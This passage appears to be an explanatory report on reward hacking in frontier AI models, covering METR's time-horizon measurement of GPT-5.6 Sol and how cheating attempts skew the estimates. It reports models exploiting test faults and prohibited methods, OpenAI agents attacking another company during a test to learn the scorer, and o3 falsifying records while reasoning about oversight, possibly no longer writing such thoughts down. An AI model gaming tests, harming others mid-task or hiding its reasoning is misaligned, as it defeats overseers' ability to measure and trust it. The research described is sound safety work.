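Outside researchers can also observe how a finished model behaves. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

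| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same attempts. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. A developer whose grader missed the cheating would have seen only the last row, and would have rewarded the cheating attempts as successes in training.

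METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test in July. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

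Such observations fit with training having rewarded cheating, but they don't show which environments were responsible. A finished model's weights combine small changes from a huge number of tasks, with no record of which task contributed what. The habit could also have come from pre-training text or from a few cheating attempts in the fine-tuning data. METR adds that the test's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Outsiders rarely know which environments the developer used, so they can't check whether a trick seen in testing ever earned a reward in training.

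The model's written reasoning gives only limited help in explaining its actions. OpenAI says the reasons for o3's misaligned actions can't be read directly from it. In one test about falsifying records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of attempts late in capabilities training to 0.7% at release, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

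To show that an environment caused a habit, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without that environment, or with the environment's faults fixed, and compare the two. Golechha and colleagues could do this with small models and three exploits. Repeating it for every suspect environment in a large training run would be extremely expensive. A cheaper first step would be to record how often the model cheats in each environment during training, which would at least show which environments to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents and investigate how training produced the motives behind them, preferably with independent researchers.
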